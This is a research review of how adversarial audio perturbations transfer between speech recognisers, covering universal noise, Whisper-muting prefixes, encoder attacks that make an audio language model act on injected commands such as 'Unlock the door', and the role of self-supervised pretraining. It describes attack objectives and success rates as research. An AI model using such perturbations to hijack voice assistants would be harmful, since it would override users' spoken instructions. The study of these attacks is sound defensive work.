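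Between the two highest loudness limits, success on DeepSpeech stayed level while success on WaveNet rose by half. This could mean that WaveNet is simply sensitive to noise, or that the models share a weakness that takes a stronger perturbation to exploit on WaveNet.

Neekhara and colleagues call the perturbation "quasi-imperceptible" and compare a 32 dB difference to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. They provide sound samples but report no listening test. The decibel figures may also make the perturbation seem quieter than it is. Speech has loud peaks and long quiet stretches, but a perturbation clipped at a fixed limit can stay near its maximum throughout. Its average energy is therefore probably closer to that of the speech than the peaks suggest. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) tested a similar method on sound classifiers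 and found that people could hear the added noise but still recognised the sounds.

### A speaker-recognition test with no transfer

A test in speaker recognition used models that differ more. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) applied a ready-made universal perturbation, computed on SincNet, to five x-vector systems. SincNet learns its own filters from the raw waveform, while x-vector systems start from log-mel features and reduce a recording to one vector that represents the voice. The task was to identify the speaker from among 40.

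With the perturbation added, every system still identified at least 99.9% of the recordings correctly, even though the perturbation could be as large as 0.3 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. Joshi and colleagues conclude that attacks do not transfer from models very different from the target.

The systems were also hard to disturb in general because they had been trained on speech with added noise and echoes. But when the team had full access and computed a perturbation for each recording in several steps, a limit of 0.01 was enough to reduce accuracy to 0.2% or less. The SincNet perturbation did not exploit these weaknesses, even with a limit thirty times as large. Joshi and colleagues also cite their earlier study, in which perturbations made for single recordings did transfer from small x-vector systems to larger ones. These two outcomes fit the idea that perturbations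 transfer between similar models, but not the idea that universal perturbations transfer better.

Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *DUAP* when they tested a universal perturbation that Hanina and colleagues designed to fool speaker recognition. It made one system, ECAPA-TDNN, name the attacker's chosen speaker for 99% of recordings, but the rate on five other systems was between 4 and 31%. A second universal perturbation, by Xie and colleagues, reached 73% on ECAPA-TDNN and between 0 and 33% on the others.

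### Muting Whisper

The clearest separation of the two properties comes from Whisper. Its decoder writes text until it produces a special end-of-text token. If that token comes first, the transcript is empty. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound $a$ that brings this about when it precedes any recording:

$$\max_{a}\;\prod_{j=1}^{J}P\big(y_1=\text{end-of-text}\;\big|\;a\oplus x^{(j)}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert a\rVert_\infty\le 0.02$$

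Here $y_1$ is the first token of the transcript and $a\oplus x^{(j)}$ is the sound followed by the recording. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, is quieter than typical speech, and probably resembles static. Raina and colleagues made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest ("tiny") to "medium", in English-only and multilingual versions. On unseen audiobook recordings, the sounds left between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcripts empty, while random noise of the same length left none empty.

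The same sounds left more than 90% of transcripts blank across TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings. The failures were mostly on long recordings, and even there the transcripts were less than two thirds of their usual length.

The result was weaker when the multilingual models translated foreign speech into English instead of transcribing English. The table gives the share of outputs that the sounds silenced.

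| Whisper model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

This test changes both the language of the speech and the instruction to the decoder, so we cannot tell which weakened the attack. Either way, a sound that works on nearly all English recordings can fail on the same model when the model's task changes.

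The sounds did not transfer between models. Raina and colleagues tried the sound made for tiny on base, small and medium, and the sound made for medium on small, base and tiny. In all six cases, the sound silenced 0% of transcripts, and the transcripts kept their normal length of 17 to 18 words. These models share a design and a developer, so they resemble each other far more than DeepSpeech resembles WaveNet.

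The contrast with Neekhara and colleagues' result comes partly from where the perturbation goes. Noise laid over speech still disturbs the speech even if its optimised pattern has no specific effect on the target model. A prefix does not overlap with the speech, so it leaves the speech intact if it fails in its one specific purpose. The prefix test, in which the optimised pattern did not transfer, is therefore the cleaner measure of transfer.

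### Why a special token has no common sound

Raina and colleagues attribute the failure to the token itself. Every Whisper model learned the sound of the word "boy" from recordings, but the end-of-text token marks the end of a transcript and corresponds to nothing that anyone says. Each model could therefore represent the token differently, so there is no reason to expect a sound that triggers it in one model to trigger it in another.

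They tried to measure this. Whisper stores a vector $w_r$ for each token $r$ and, at each step, picks the token whose vector best matches the decoder's internal state. For a model $\theta$, let $\rho(r;\theta)$ be the list of similarities between $r$ and all the tokens that stand for real words or parts of words. If two models $\theta_m$ and $\theta_n$ give a token the same place among the others, the two lists should be alike, so the team computes their distance:

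$$s(r;\theta_m,\theta_n)=\lVert\rho(r;\theta_m)-\rho(r;\theta_n)\rVert_2$$

For the English-only versions of tiny and base, the distance is 12.1 for the end-of-text token, compared with an average of 3.5 for tokens with a real sound. The nearest neighbours of "boy" are also more consistent across models than those of the end-of-text token. The tokens nearest to "boy" include "boys" in all four multilingual models and "girl" in three of them. Those nearest to the end-of-text token include "Male" and "Pro" in tiny, but "Everyone" and "sound" in medium.

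However, the measure predicts transfer poorly. Raina and colleagues expect that a common muting sound can exist if the token's distance is no more than two standard deviations above the average for real sounds. By their figures, five of the twelve pairs of models meet this condition, but all four that were in the transfer experiment showed 0%. This may be because the vectors can place words like "girl" and "boy" close together for their meaning rather than their sound, which makes them an imperfect guide to how a token sounds. The simple argument that nobody ever pronounces the token is more convincing than the geometry.

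The team also trained single sounds on several English-only models at once, but no sound worked on more than two models, even though the team kept the best of three attempts. A sound trained on tiny, base and small silenced 98% of transcripts on tiny and 99% on base but none on small. Another, trained on four models, silenced 95% on tiny and 98% on medium but none on base or small. Neither of these pairs passes the distance test, which suggests that each sound combined two separate tricks, one for each model, rather than using one that worked on both.

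Joint training also differs from transfer, because the sound was trained on every model it silenced. Joint training could help an attacker who knows which few models a service might use. Against an unknown model, it helps only if the sound also works on models outside the training group.

### New data sets or new models

Later work extended the method, and it matters in each case whether the team tried another model or only other recordings.

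In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) tested whether sounds made to attack one model would work on another. They relaxed the goal so that the end-of-text token could come anywhere within the first few tokens, hoping for a quieter attack that might also transfer better. They made sounds on the English-only versions of tiny and small, and tested each on both. With the original goal, the sounds silenced 80% and 95% of transcripts on the models they were made on and none on the other model. With the relaxed goal, they still silenced none on the other model, where the word error rate stayed between 35 and 36%, about the same as without an attack. The experiment used only part of one collection of talks and mostly single runs, and one attack on small never converged. Still, it repeats Raina and colleagues' finding with different speech and a different goal.

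Other researchers attacked audio language models, which pass speech through an encoder to a large language model. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) reports short sounds that mute such a model or make it perform a task other than the one in its text prompt, with success rates above 95%. Some of the sounds work only when the speaker is of a certain gender or uses a certain language. An attacker can therefore choose how wide a range of recordings a perturbation works on, but this choice does not affect how many models it fools.

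In December 2025, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025), attacked Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model from Alibaba whose encoder is Whisper-large-v3. They synthesised a spoken command, recorded how the encoder represents it, and searched for one perturbation that moves the representation of any recording towards that of the command. For a recording $x$, the loss is

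$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(1-\cos(A_k,B_k)\big)$$

where $A_k$ is the encoder's output for the altered recording in frame $k$, $B_k$ is its output for the command, and $L$ is the number of frames. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The search never uses the language model that follows, which makes it nearly four times as fast as one through the whole system.

The team counted a success only if the transcript matched the command, allowing some alternative spellings for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen". Across three unseen data sets, the success rate averaged 73% for "Hey Qwen", 93% for "Unlock the door" and 92% for "I will delete your data". The lowest individual rate was 61%, for "Hey Qwen" on one-second clips of single words. Random noise never produced any of the commands, but this is a weaker control than it would be for an untargeted attack, because noise often causes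 some error but hardly ever produces a specific sentence.

Ziv and colleagues describe these results as "cross-domain transfer", but every experiment used Qwen2-Audio. They argue that the danger extends to other products because many reuse the same open encoder. This is plausible for systems with the same weights, including lightly fine-tuned copies of a public model, but the argument depends on the shared encoder, not on the perturbation's universality.

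### Loud noise on commercial services

The universal perturbations that transfer best to unfamiliar recognisers are also much louder. Sun and colleagues made a perturbation on Whisper-small from 500 recordings and tested it on DeepSpeech2 and three Chinese commercial services. For comparison, they tested two earlier attacks on recognisers, AdvDDoS and one by Zong and colleagues, and the two speaker-recognition attacks by Hanina and Xie. An attack on a recording counts as a success if at least half the characters in the transcript are wrong.

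| Universal attack | SNR | DeepSpeech2 | Tencent | Alibaba | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | −21.8 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDDoS | −10.2 dB | 100% | 18% | 54% | 37% |
| Sun and colleagues | −7.0 dB | 100% | 84% | 84% | 60% |
| Xie and colleagues | 11.9 dB | 6% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Hanina and colleagues | 21.7 dB | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At an SNR of −7 dB, the noise in Sun and colleagues' audio has about five times the energy of the speech. They describe the audio as high in quality, but software that estimates listeners' ratings gave it 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. In Zong and colleagues' audio, the noise has about 150 times the energy of the speech, so a person can't understand any of it either. A recogniser's failure on such audio does not reveal any particular weakness.

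An attack's design must matter as well as its loudness, because AdvDDoS is louder than the attack of Sun and colleagues but does worse on all three services. Sun and colleagues wanted only to spoil the transcript on other systems, but they pushed Whisper towards a fixed target sentence. They report that this transfers better than pushing it away from the correct transcript.

Jin and colleagues use the same idea in AudioShield, which is meant to protect phone calls from automatic surveillance. They argue that ordinary universal noise has to be loud to work on every recording. AudioShield instead converts speech into a compressed code, adds a fixed perturbation to the code, and turns the result back into sound. During training, they bring the perturbation closer to the code of a spoken target sentence. They report success rates above 75% on seven recognisers, including Google's and Amazon's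 services, with better sound quality than earlier universal attacks. The perturbation is fixed only in the code, so the change to the sound can differ between recordings.

The benefit of a target sentence suggests that the perturbation may transfer because it takes on features of real speech. Other recognisers may then respond to it much as they would to a second voice in the room. Transfer would require only that the models can recognise speech, as with the hidden commands that sound like noise, and not that they share a special flaw.

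Universality removes one obstacle to transfer, the dependence on a particular recording, but not the dependence on the model, which can be strong, as Whisper's muting sounds show. Transfer also doesn't require universality, since Yeehaw Junction fitted its changes to each clip and they still transferred well between commercial services. Testing whether universality helps would require making universal and clip-specific perturbations on the same proxy, at the same loudness, and trying both on the same target alongside random noise. Neekhara and colleagues tried only universal perturbations on WaveNet, without the noise comparison, so their result can't show whether universality helps.

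## Transfer between models with self-supervised pretraining

In 2022, Olivier and colleagues found that a quiet perturbation made using two speech recognisers also pushed several others, with different sizes and training methods, towards the sentence the attacker had chosen. All of these models had self-supervised pretraining, on recordings without transcripts. By contrast, sounds that muted one Whisper model had no effect on the others, even though the Whisper models share a design and a developer.

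### Learning from speech without transcripts

Transcribed speech is expensive, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have far too little of it to train a recogniser in the usual way. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network can learn mostly from untranscribed recordings. After pretraining on 53,200 hours of audiobooks, the larger model needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech and a language model to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clean test recordings.

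The network has two parts. Seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound, and a Transformer then combines these vectors. During pretraining, the software hides some of the vectors from the Transformer. Each time step has a 6.5% chance of starting a hidden stretch of ten steps, and the stretches may overlap, so the hidden share is about

$$1-(1-0.065)^{10}\approx 0.49$$

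For each hidden step $t$, the Transformer has to recognise what was there. It chooses among 101 candidates: a simplified code $q_t$ for the real sound, and 100 codes from other hidden steps in the same recording. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,q_t)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_{\tilde q}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(c_t,\tilde q)/\kappa\big)}$$

where $c_t$ is the Transformer's output, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, the sum covers all 101 candidates, and $\kappa$ is 0.1. If the output is equally similar to every candidate, the right one gets a probability of 1/101 and the loss is 4.6. If the similarity is 0.8 for the right code and 0.3 for all the others, the probability rises to about 60% and the loss falls to 0.5. To do well, the network has to learn which sounds tend to occur together, and it learns the codes themselves during the same training.

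Later models still hide parts of the audio but train on a different task. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) sorts the frames of the training audio into clusters of similar sounds and trains the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. The first round of training uses 100 clusters based on MFCC features, and the second uses 500 based on features the network learned in the first. MFCC features therefore have some influence on HuBERT through the first set of labels, even though the model takes raw waveforms as input.

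Baevski, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *data2vec*, do without codes and clusters. They run two copies of the network, a teacher that receives the whole recording and a student that receives the version with gaps. The student has to reproduce the average output of the teacher's top eight layers at each hidden step. The teacher's weights $\Delta$ slowly follow the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\Delta\leftarrow\tau\Delta+(1-\tau)\theta$$

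With $\tau=0.999$, the value at the start of training, each update moves the teacher a thousandth of the way towards the student.

Like HuBERT, Microsoft's WavLM learns to predict cluster labels for speech. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) made the task harder by mixing a second voice or background noise into about a fifth of the recordings and training the network to predict the labels of the original speech.

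Pretraining produces a network that represents speech but doesn't output text. To turn wav2vec 2.0 into a recogniser, Baevski and colleagues add an output layer that scores characters and train it with the CTC loss on transcribed speech. They train only this layer for the first 10,000 updates, then train the Transformer as well. The convolutional layers stay frozen throughout. HuBERT's fine-tuning also freezes these layers, and Data2Vec follows the wav2vec 2.0 procedure. The convolutional layers, which process the audio first, are therefore never trained on transcripts in these recognisers.

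### How closely the models are related

All four designs begin with the same seven convolutional layers, down to the number, width and spacing of the filters. The Base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM each have 12 Transformer layers and about 95 million parameters, and the Large versions each have 24 layers and about 317 million. HuBERT also has an X-Large version with 48 layers and nearly a billion parameters. WavLM's Transformer handles the distance between two frames slightly differently.

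The training data overlap as well. The smaller models mostly learned from the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and many of the larger ones from Libri-Light, a collection of about 60,000 hours. Both consist of audiobooks that volunteers recorded for the LibriVox project. The larger WavLM models add podcasts, YouTube videos and speeches from the European Parliament, for a total of 94,000 hours.

Some of the models are also related through their training labels. Hsu and colleagues trained HuBERT-Large and HuBERT-X-Large on clusters computed from the ninth layer of HuBERT-Base. Chen and colleagues used clusters from the same layer for the larger versions of WavLM, and clusters from an earlier round of HuBERT for the Base version. These networks have different weights, but they were trained to predict similar labels. Transfer between them is therefore weaker evidence for the effect of pretraining in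 general than transfer from HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0 or Data2Vec, which do not use HuBERT's labels.

### The first signs of targeted transfer

Olivier and Raj had already seen some targeted transfer in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. For each of 100 LibriSpeech recordings, they used whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the true sentence, and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 5,000 steps on one proxy at a time. The table converts their error rates into the targeted success rate defined earlier, which is roughly the share of the attacker's words that appear in the transcript.

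| Made on | Tried on | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC output | LSTM encoder-decoder with the same encoder | 14% |
| Transformer, CTC output | LSTM encoder-decoder | 4% |
| LSTM, CTC output | Transformer encoder-decoder | 0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours of transcripts | wav2vec 2.0 Base, 100 hours | 52% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 100 hours of transcripts | wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours | 39% |
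| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours of transcripts | wav2vec 2.0 Large | 9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours | 37% |

The two Base models started from the same pretrained weights, so transfer between them is not very surprising. The 37% rate from Large to Base is more interesting because those models differ in size and started from different weights. Olivier and Raj took it as a sign that the architecture and pretraining matter, not only the weights. However, this result comes from a single pair of models, and the rate from Base to Large was only 9%.

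### A stronger attack

For the main study, Olivier and colleagues worked with Abdullah, whose survey had found no targeted transfer between copies of DeepSpeech. They used 85 sentences from LibriSpeech and designed the search to avoid overfitting to one proxy model.

They combined two proxies, $f_1$ and $f_2$, so the search had to find a perturbation that worked on both. In essence, it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;L\big(f_1(x+\delta),t\big)+L\big(f_2(x+\delta),t\big)+c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon$$

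This alone does not guarantee that the result will work on a third model, so the team also left dropout on. Dropout switches off a random set of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. With dropout on, each step of the attack runs against a slightly different version of the proxies, so a perturbation that depends on a few particular units keeps failing.

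Finally, they used a third model to decide when to stop. If the search runs too long, the perturbation keeps improving on the proxies but becomes less effective on other models, and testing it on a third model shows when this starts. That model is then no longer an unseen target, because its responses influenced which perturbation they kept. But an attacker could do the same, since all these models can be downloaded.

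The final perturbations had an SNR of about 30 dB. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* estimates that people stop noticing noise at roughly 30 to 40 dB.

### Results by type of pretraining

The table groups the targets by how they were pretrained.

| Pretraining of the target | Models | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on data similar to the proxies' | 6 | 50–81% |
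| Self-supervised, on other data | 2 | about 20% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% |

These rates include partial credit for partly correct sentences, so they would be lower under the exact-match standard used in the DeepSpeech experiments. They are still much higher than in those experiments, where the attackers' phrases never transferred.

With 85 sentences, sampling error could move any of these rates by up to about 11 percentage points in either direction. The gap between 50% and 20% is too large for that to explain, but the gap between 20% and 8% is less certain. The lowest rates may also be partly due to chance matches. If the attacker's sentence has ten words and the transcript happens to have "the" in the right place, that one word can add 10 percentage points to that sentence's score.

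The two models in the middle row also had self-supervised pretraining, but on different data, and they produced far fewer of the attacker's words. This suggests that self-supervised pretraining alone is not enough for attacks to transfer well. With only two models, we cannot be sure that the data caused the difference.

On the four models in the last row, the perturbations had an untargeted success rate between 63 and 91%, so most of the transcribed words were wrong, though they were not what the attacker wanted. Some of these errors would have occurred on clean speech, and any kind of noise might have caused others. However, in the earlier experiments by Olivier and Raj, a different perturbation at 30 dB raised the word error rate of a Transformer without self-supervised pretraining only from 4.11% to 4.13%, and that of an LSTM model from 5.0% to 6.9%. If the four models tolerate faint noise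 about as well, the loudness of the perturbations alone cannot explain rates above 60%.

The perturbations therefore seem to have disrupted recognisers of all the kinds tested, as Kenansville does by a different method, but to have moved the transcript towards a chosen sentence mainly on models whose pretraining resembled the proxies'. Only this second effect needs an explanation based on self-supervised pretraining, such as the overlapping features that Olivier and colleagues propose.

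### Removing the pretraining

The comparison by groups does not rule out other explanations. Abdullah and colleagues identified six factors that affect targeted transfer, and two of the factors that hinder it, MFCC features and recurrent layers, are absent from the whole wav2vec 2.0 family. Any recogniser without them might be vulnerable, whether or not it was pretrained. The proxies were also pretrained, so the four models in the last row might have resisted the attack simply because they were unlike the proxies.

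Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 that had the same architecture but were pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio, 960 hours or none. They used the versions both as proxies and as targets, to test separately whether a model without pretraining is harder to attack and whether it is less useful for making attacks.

They scored this comparison by characters instead of words. A word counts only if every letter is right, so a word-level score can stay at zero even as the transcript gets closer to the attacker's sentence. A character-level score captures such partial effects, but it also counts coincidental matches. Suppose the attacker wants "stop the car" and the recogniser outputs "many men ran". No word is right, but both phrases have 12 characters, counting spaces, and the two spaces and one "a" match. Nine substitutions turn one phrase into the other, so the character-level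 success is 25%.

Most unrelated sentences score a little below 20%, so only scores above about 20% count as evidence of transfer. Even those scores overstate the transfer, because part of the match is due to chance. If chance alone gives 20%, a score of 40% is only a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect result.

The team concluded in 2022 that self-supervised learning was the main cause of the transfer. The workshop version of the paper, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2023), calls it only "a major cause", which fits the evidence better. By removing pretraining from one architecture, the team showed that pretraining matters in that architecture. Because they did not vary the architecture, they could not show that pretraining matters more than architecture does. They also could not show that adding pretraining to a very different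 recogniser would make it vulnerable.

### Were the models without pretraining good enough?

The comparison also depends on the quality of the model without pretraining. Olivier and colleagues had to train their own, which had a word error rate of 9.1%. Baevski and colleagues had reached 3.0% with the same Large architecture, also without pretraining or a language model. The model in the ablation thus made three times as many errors as this architecture can achieve, so its different behaviour under attack might be due to poor training rather than the lack of pretraining.

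The team anticipated this objection and added two control models. Both were wav2vec 2.0 Base models with normal pretraining, one fine-tuned on only one hour of transcribed speech and the other on ten. According to Baevski and colleagues, such models have word error rates of 24.5% and 11.1% without a language model, so they are less accurate than the model without pretraining. Attacks made on other models still worked on them, so a high error rate on clean speech evidently does not protect a target.

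The control models were weak proxies, though, and the model without pretraining served as both target and proxy in the comparison. The controls support the view that it resists attacks made on other models because it lacks pretraining. But attacks made on it may fail on other models because it was poorly trained, since the controls show that a pretrained model with little fine-tuning can also be a poor proxy.

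The controls also do not perfectly match the model they are meant to check. They had learned much about speech but little about spelling, whereas the other model had learned only from transcribed speech and had learned poorly. A model without pretraining that reached the known 3.0% would have been a more direct test.

### How much depends on the strong attack

With a single proxy and 1,000 steps, Olivier and colleagues' attack had a word-level targeted success rate of zero for most pairs of models. The highest rates between different models, up to 55%, came from perturbations made on HuBERT-Large.

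Shared pretraining therefore makes targeted transfer possible but does not guarantee it. An attacker who searched less carefully would probably have concluded that these models were as resistant as the older ones. This also complicates comparisons with earlier research, because nobody knows how much transfer an equally careful search would have found in the DeepSpeech experiments. Olivier and Raj's experiments allow a fairer comparison because they used one procedure throughout, and attacks still transferred better between the wav2vec 2.0 pairs than between most of the others.

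It is not clear why HuBERT-Large was the best proxy. Part of the reason may be that it was trained on labels similar to those used for HuBERT-X-Large and the WavLM models. That would not explain any success on wav2vec 2.0 or Data2Vec.

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* also shows that pretrained models do not share every weakness. Olivier and Raj made perturbations at two levels of loudness using the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Base network, before any fine-tuning. They pushed the network's internal representation of the speech as far as possible from the normal one. The table gives word error rates.

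| Target | Clean | 30 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours of transcripts | 3.5% | 48.8% | 96.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 2.9% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 6.9% | 23.5% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.4% |

The perturbation has ten times as much energy at 20 dB as at 30 dB, and it did more damage to every model. But even at 20 dB, wav2vec 2.0 Large was affected less than the LSTM model, which had no self-supervised pretraining. Large should have been affected much more if pretrained models shared all their weaknesses. The attack may have transferred so badly because it had no target sentence. Sun and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that pushing a recogniser towards a target sentence transfers better than pushing it away from the correct one.

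A recogniser's language model can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Baevski and colleagues report that a simple language model, based on sequences of up to four words, reduced the word error rate of the model fine-tuned on one hour of transcribed speech from 24.5% to 5.5%. It replaces misspelled or unlikely words with likely ones. In an attack, the same correction could complete a sentence that the perturbation had only partly produced, or restore some of the original words. Success rates with and without a language model are therefore not directly comparable.

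### Audiobooks and commercial services

All 85 sentences came from LibriSpeech, which most of the models were also trained on. Models trained on the same kind of recordings may respond to them in unusually similar ways. Speech from phone calls or meetings, with background noise and interruptions, would be a harder test of whether the attack depends on this similarity. The attack's lower success on models pretrained with other data is some evidence that it does.

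The team tested the attack only on models that researchers can download, not on any commercial service. A company may use a different architecture, private training data, audio compression or several recognisers at once. The results show that a private model is at risk if it resembles the public ones closely enough, but they don't show how many commercial services use such a model.

### Later tests by other researchers

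A 2026 experiment by a different team, in *Hearing the Unspoken*, provides a partial check. The attack works on live speech. A small network takes the first seconds of a recording and a language model's guess at what the speaker will say next, and produces a three-second perturbation to play over the speech that follows. The attack aims only to cause errors, not to make the model output a chosen sentence.

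The researchers trained the attack on wav2vec 2.0 Large and tested it on HuBERT-Large, then did the reverse. Both recognisers have a word error rate of about 2% on clean speech. The transferred attack raised the average word error rate to 11.3% on HuBERT-Large and 8.4% on wav2vec 2.0 Large. In its most effective configuration, the attack raised the error rate of the model it was trained on to 35.6%.

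Some of the effect transfers between the two designs, but much less than the results of Olivier and colleagues might suggest, especially since the perturbation was louder (an SNR of 20 dB). But the attack was also much more restricted. It used one proxy, could not adjust the perturbation to words the speaker had not yet said, and left everything outside the three seconds unchanged, which limits how high the error rate can go. Because the attack had no target sentence, the experiment cannot confirm or contradict the most surprising result of 2022.

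Other recent papers treat transfer as an open problem. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* says that existing attacks "often transfer poorly" to recognisers that the attacker cannot inspect. *TransferBreaker* notes that a few studies have found transfer between different recognisers, but describes their tests as limited in scope and transfer as highly dependent on architecture.

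## Why shared pretraining might make attacks transfer

Targeted attacks transferred less when Olivier and colleagues removed self-supervised pretraining from one architecture. They hypothesize that pretraining leads separately trained networks to depend on many of the same features of sound, so a perturbation that manipulates those features in one network also manipulates them in others. They did not measure this overlap. The hypothesis has five steps, some better supported than others.

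### The argument from overlapping features

The argument starts with research on images by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who define a feature as any pattern in the input that helps a model predict the right answer. Some features are robust, meaning that a faint perturbation barely changes them. Others predict well in natural data, but a faint perturbation can erase or reverse them. Suppose a weak hiss at one frequency nearly always accompanies the sound "s". A recogniser can learn to use the hiss even if people never notice it, and an attacker can then add it where the speaker said "f". Training that rewards only accuracy does not penalise the use of such cues.

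An attack that exploits a cue in one model transfers if the target model uses that cue in the same way. More precise goals require more shared cues. One misread cue may be enough to spoil a word, but producing a whole sentence requires many cues to shift in the right direction at once.

The fourth step is that two accurate recognisers trained in the ordinary way on transcripts may learn quite different features, because speech is redundant and many different subsets of its features are enough to transcribe it well. The last step is that predicting hidden speech is much more demanding than transcribing it and requires nearly all the features, so two networks trained to do this end up with nearly the same set.

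As an invented example, suppose each model learns a random share of a large set of features, and an attack transfers only if the target has learned every feature the attack manipulates. The table gives the chance of transfer.

| Features the attack needs | Models learn 30% of features | Models learn 95% of features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 77% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 36% |

Some of the overlap in the right-hand column is unavoidable when both models learn most of the features. Two models that each learn 95% of the features must share at least 90% of them, but two that each learn 30% may share none.

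The last step is the most doubtful. In wav2vec 2.0 the network has to pick out a quantized code, and in HuBERT it has to predict one of a few hundred clusters, so it can ignore any detail in the waveform that doesn't help with that. WavLM's task even rewards a network for ignoring added noise. Pretraining probably does require more features than transcription, but the claim that it requires "nearly all" of them is a guess.

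After fine-tuning, a recogniser may hardly use some of the features that its pretrained network represents, and an attack on those features would not change the transcript. For shared pretraining to make attacks transfer, the models must therefore share features that affect their output, not only features that they represent.

### Two experiments with more and less precise targets

Olivier and colleagues tested the third step, the link between precision and transfer, in two experiments. The first used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary targeted attack tries to make one chosen class the most probable. The researchers made the goal more precise by choosing which $k$ classes should be most probable. With $k=1$, more than 30% of the attacks transferred to another model. As $k$ grew, the rate fell to about 10%, the same as random guessing. The attacks still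 worked on the proxy, where their success rate stayed above 95% throughout.

The drop probably isn't an effect of the scoring, which seems to credit one class at a time. If a success required all $k$ classes in the right order, it would get harder with every added class. But the chance level would also fall, to 1 in 90 for two classes, and it stayed near 10%.

Transfer might also fall as $k$ grows because an attack with more conditions to meet may meet each of them only narrowly. A narrow success on the proxy still counts as a success, but a slight difference between the models is enough to undo it. Transfer would then fall even if the two models used the same number of common features each time. Comparing attacks that succeed on the proxy by equal margins would separate the two effects.

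In the second experiment, which used speech, Olivier and colleagues trained five small Conformers (recognisers that combine convolution with a Transformer) and tried to make the transcript begin with the word "But". The attack transferred 18% of the time on average. They contrast this with the 0% rate for full sentences, but that rate was measured on the copies of DeepSpeech in the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues, so the comparison changes the model as well as the length of the target.

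A rough calculation suggests that the model matters too. If every word transferred independently at 18%, a three-word phrase such as "open the door" would transfer about 0.6% of the time. If all of the survey's targets had been that short, about 100 of its 17,243 files would have worked on another copy, but none did. Longer phrases explain part of the shortfall, and words may not succeed independently, but the DeepSpeech copies may also have been harder to attack for other reasons. Testing targets of one, two, five and ten words on the same Conformers would give a cleaner result.

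Both experiments make it more plausible that precise targets transfer badly. Neither involved self-supervised pretraining, so they can't show that pretraining increases the overlap. They are also compatible with explanations that don't involve features. For example, Abdullah and colleagues describe a hypothesis from image research that the regions of inputs on which different models make errors are so large that they intersect. An untargeted attack can succeed with any input in a model's error region. The region that produces one exact sentence must be far smaller, so two models' regions are less likely to intersect.

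### Which rival causes survive

The models to which attacks transferred best also share most of their architecture, including an output layer that scores characters. Removing pretraining reduced transfer even when the architecture stayed the same, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. The factors that Abdullah and colleagues identified in their toy recogniser suggest that a shared architecture could still be necessary for transfer.

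*Hearing the Unspoken* also tested a single universal perturbation, made on wav2vec 2.0 Large and played over the speech given to HuBERT-Large. The average word error rate rose from about 2% to 8.5%, compared with 11.3% for the main attack. That one fixed signal disturbed both models suggests that they are sensitive to some of the same things. But the models share both a way of learning and a design, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

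In speaker recognition, *AS2T* (2022) found that attacks generally worked across models of the same architecture, but that a shared architecture was neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer. The training data and the type of input also mattered. Testing whether this holds for speech recognition would require a recogniser with log-mel input and a text-generating decoder, pretrained on unlabelled speech and then attacked with audio crafted on wav2vec 2.0. Successful attacks would be strong evidence that shared pretraining helps transfer.

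Training on the same data has not been enough on its own to make attacks transfer. Abdullah and colleagues trained full-size recognisers on the same audiobooks, and full phrases did not transfer between them.

Among pretrained models, the training data does seem to matter, because attacks worked much less well on the two models that had learned from other recordings. The feature-overlap hypothesis can account for this, because a network can only learn features that occur in its recordings. But it then makes the weaker claim that self-supervision makes models alike when they learn from similar speech. Attacks might transfer badly between, say, a model pretrained on audiobooks and one pretrained on phone calls. Pretraining identical networks on similar and dissimilar collections, with no recordings in common, would show how much self-supervision and the similarity of the recordings each contribute.

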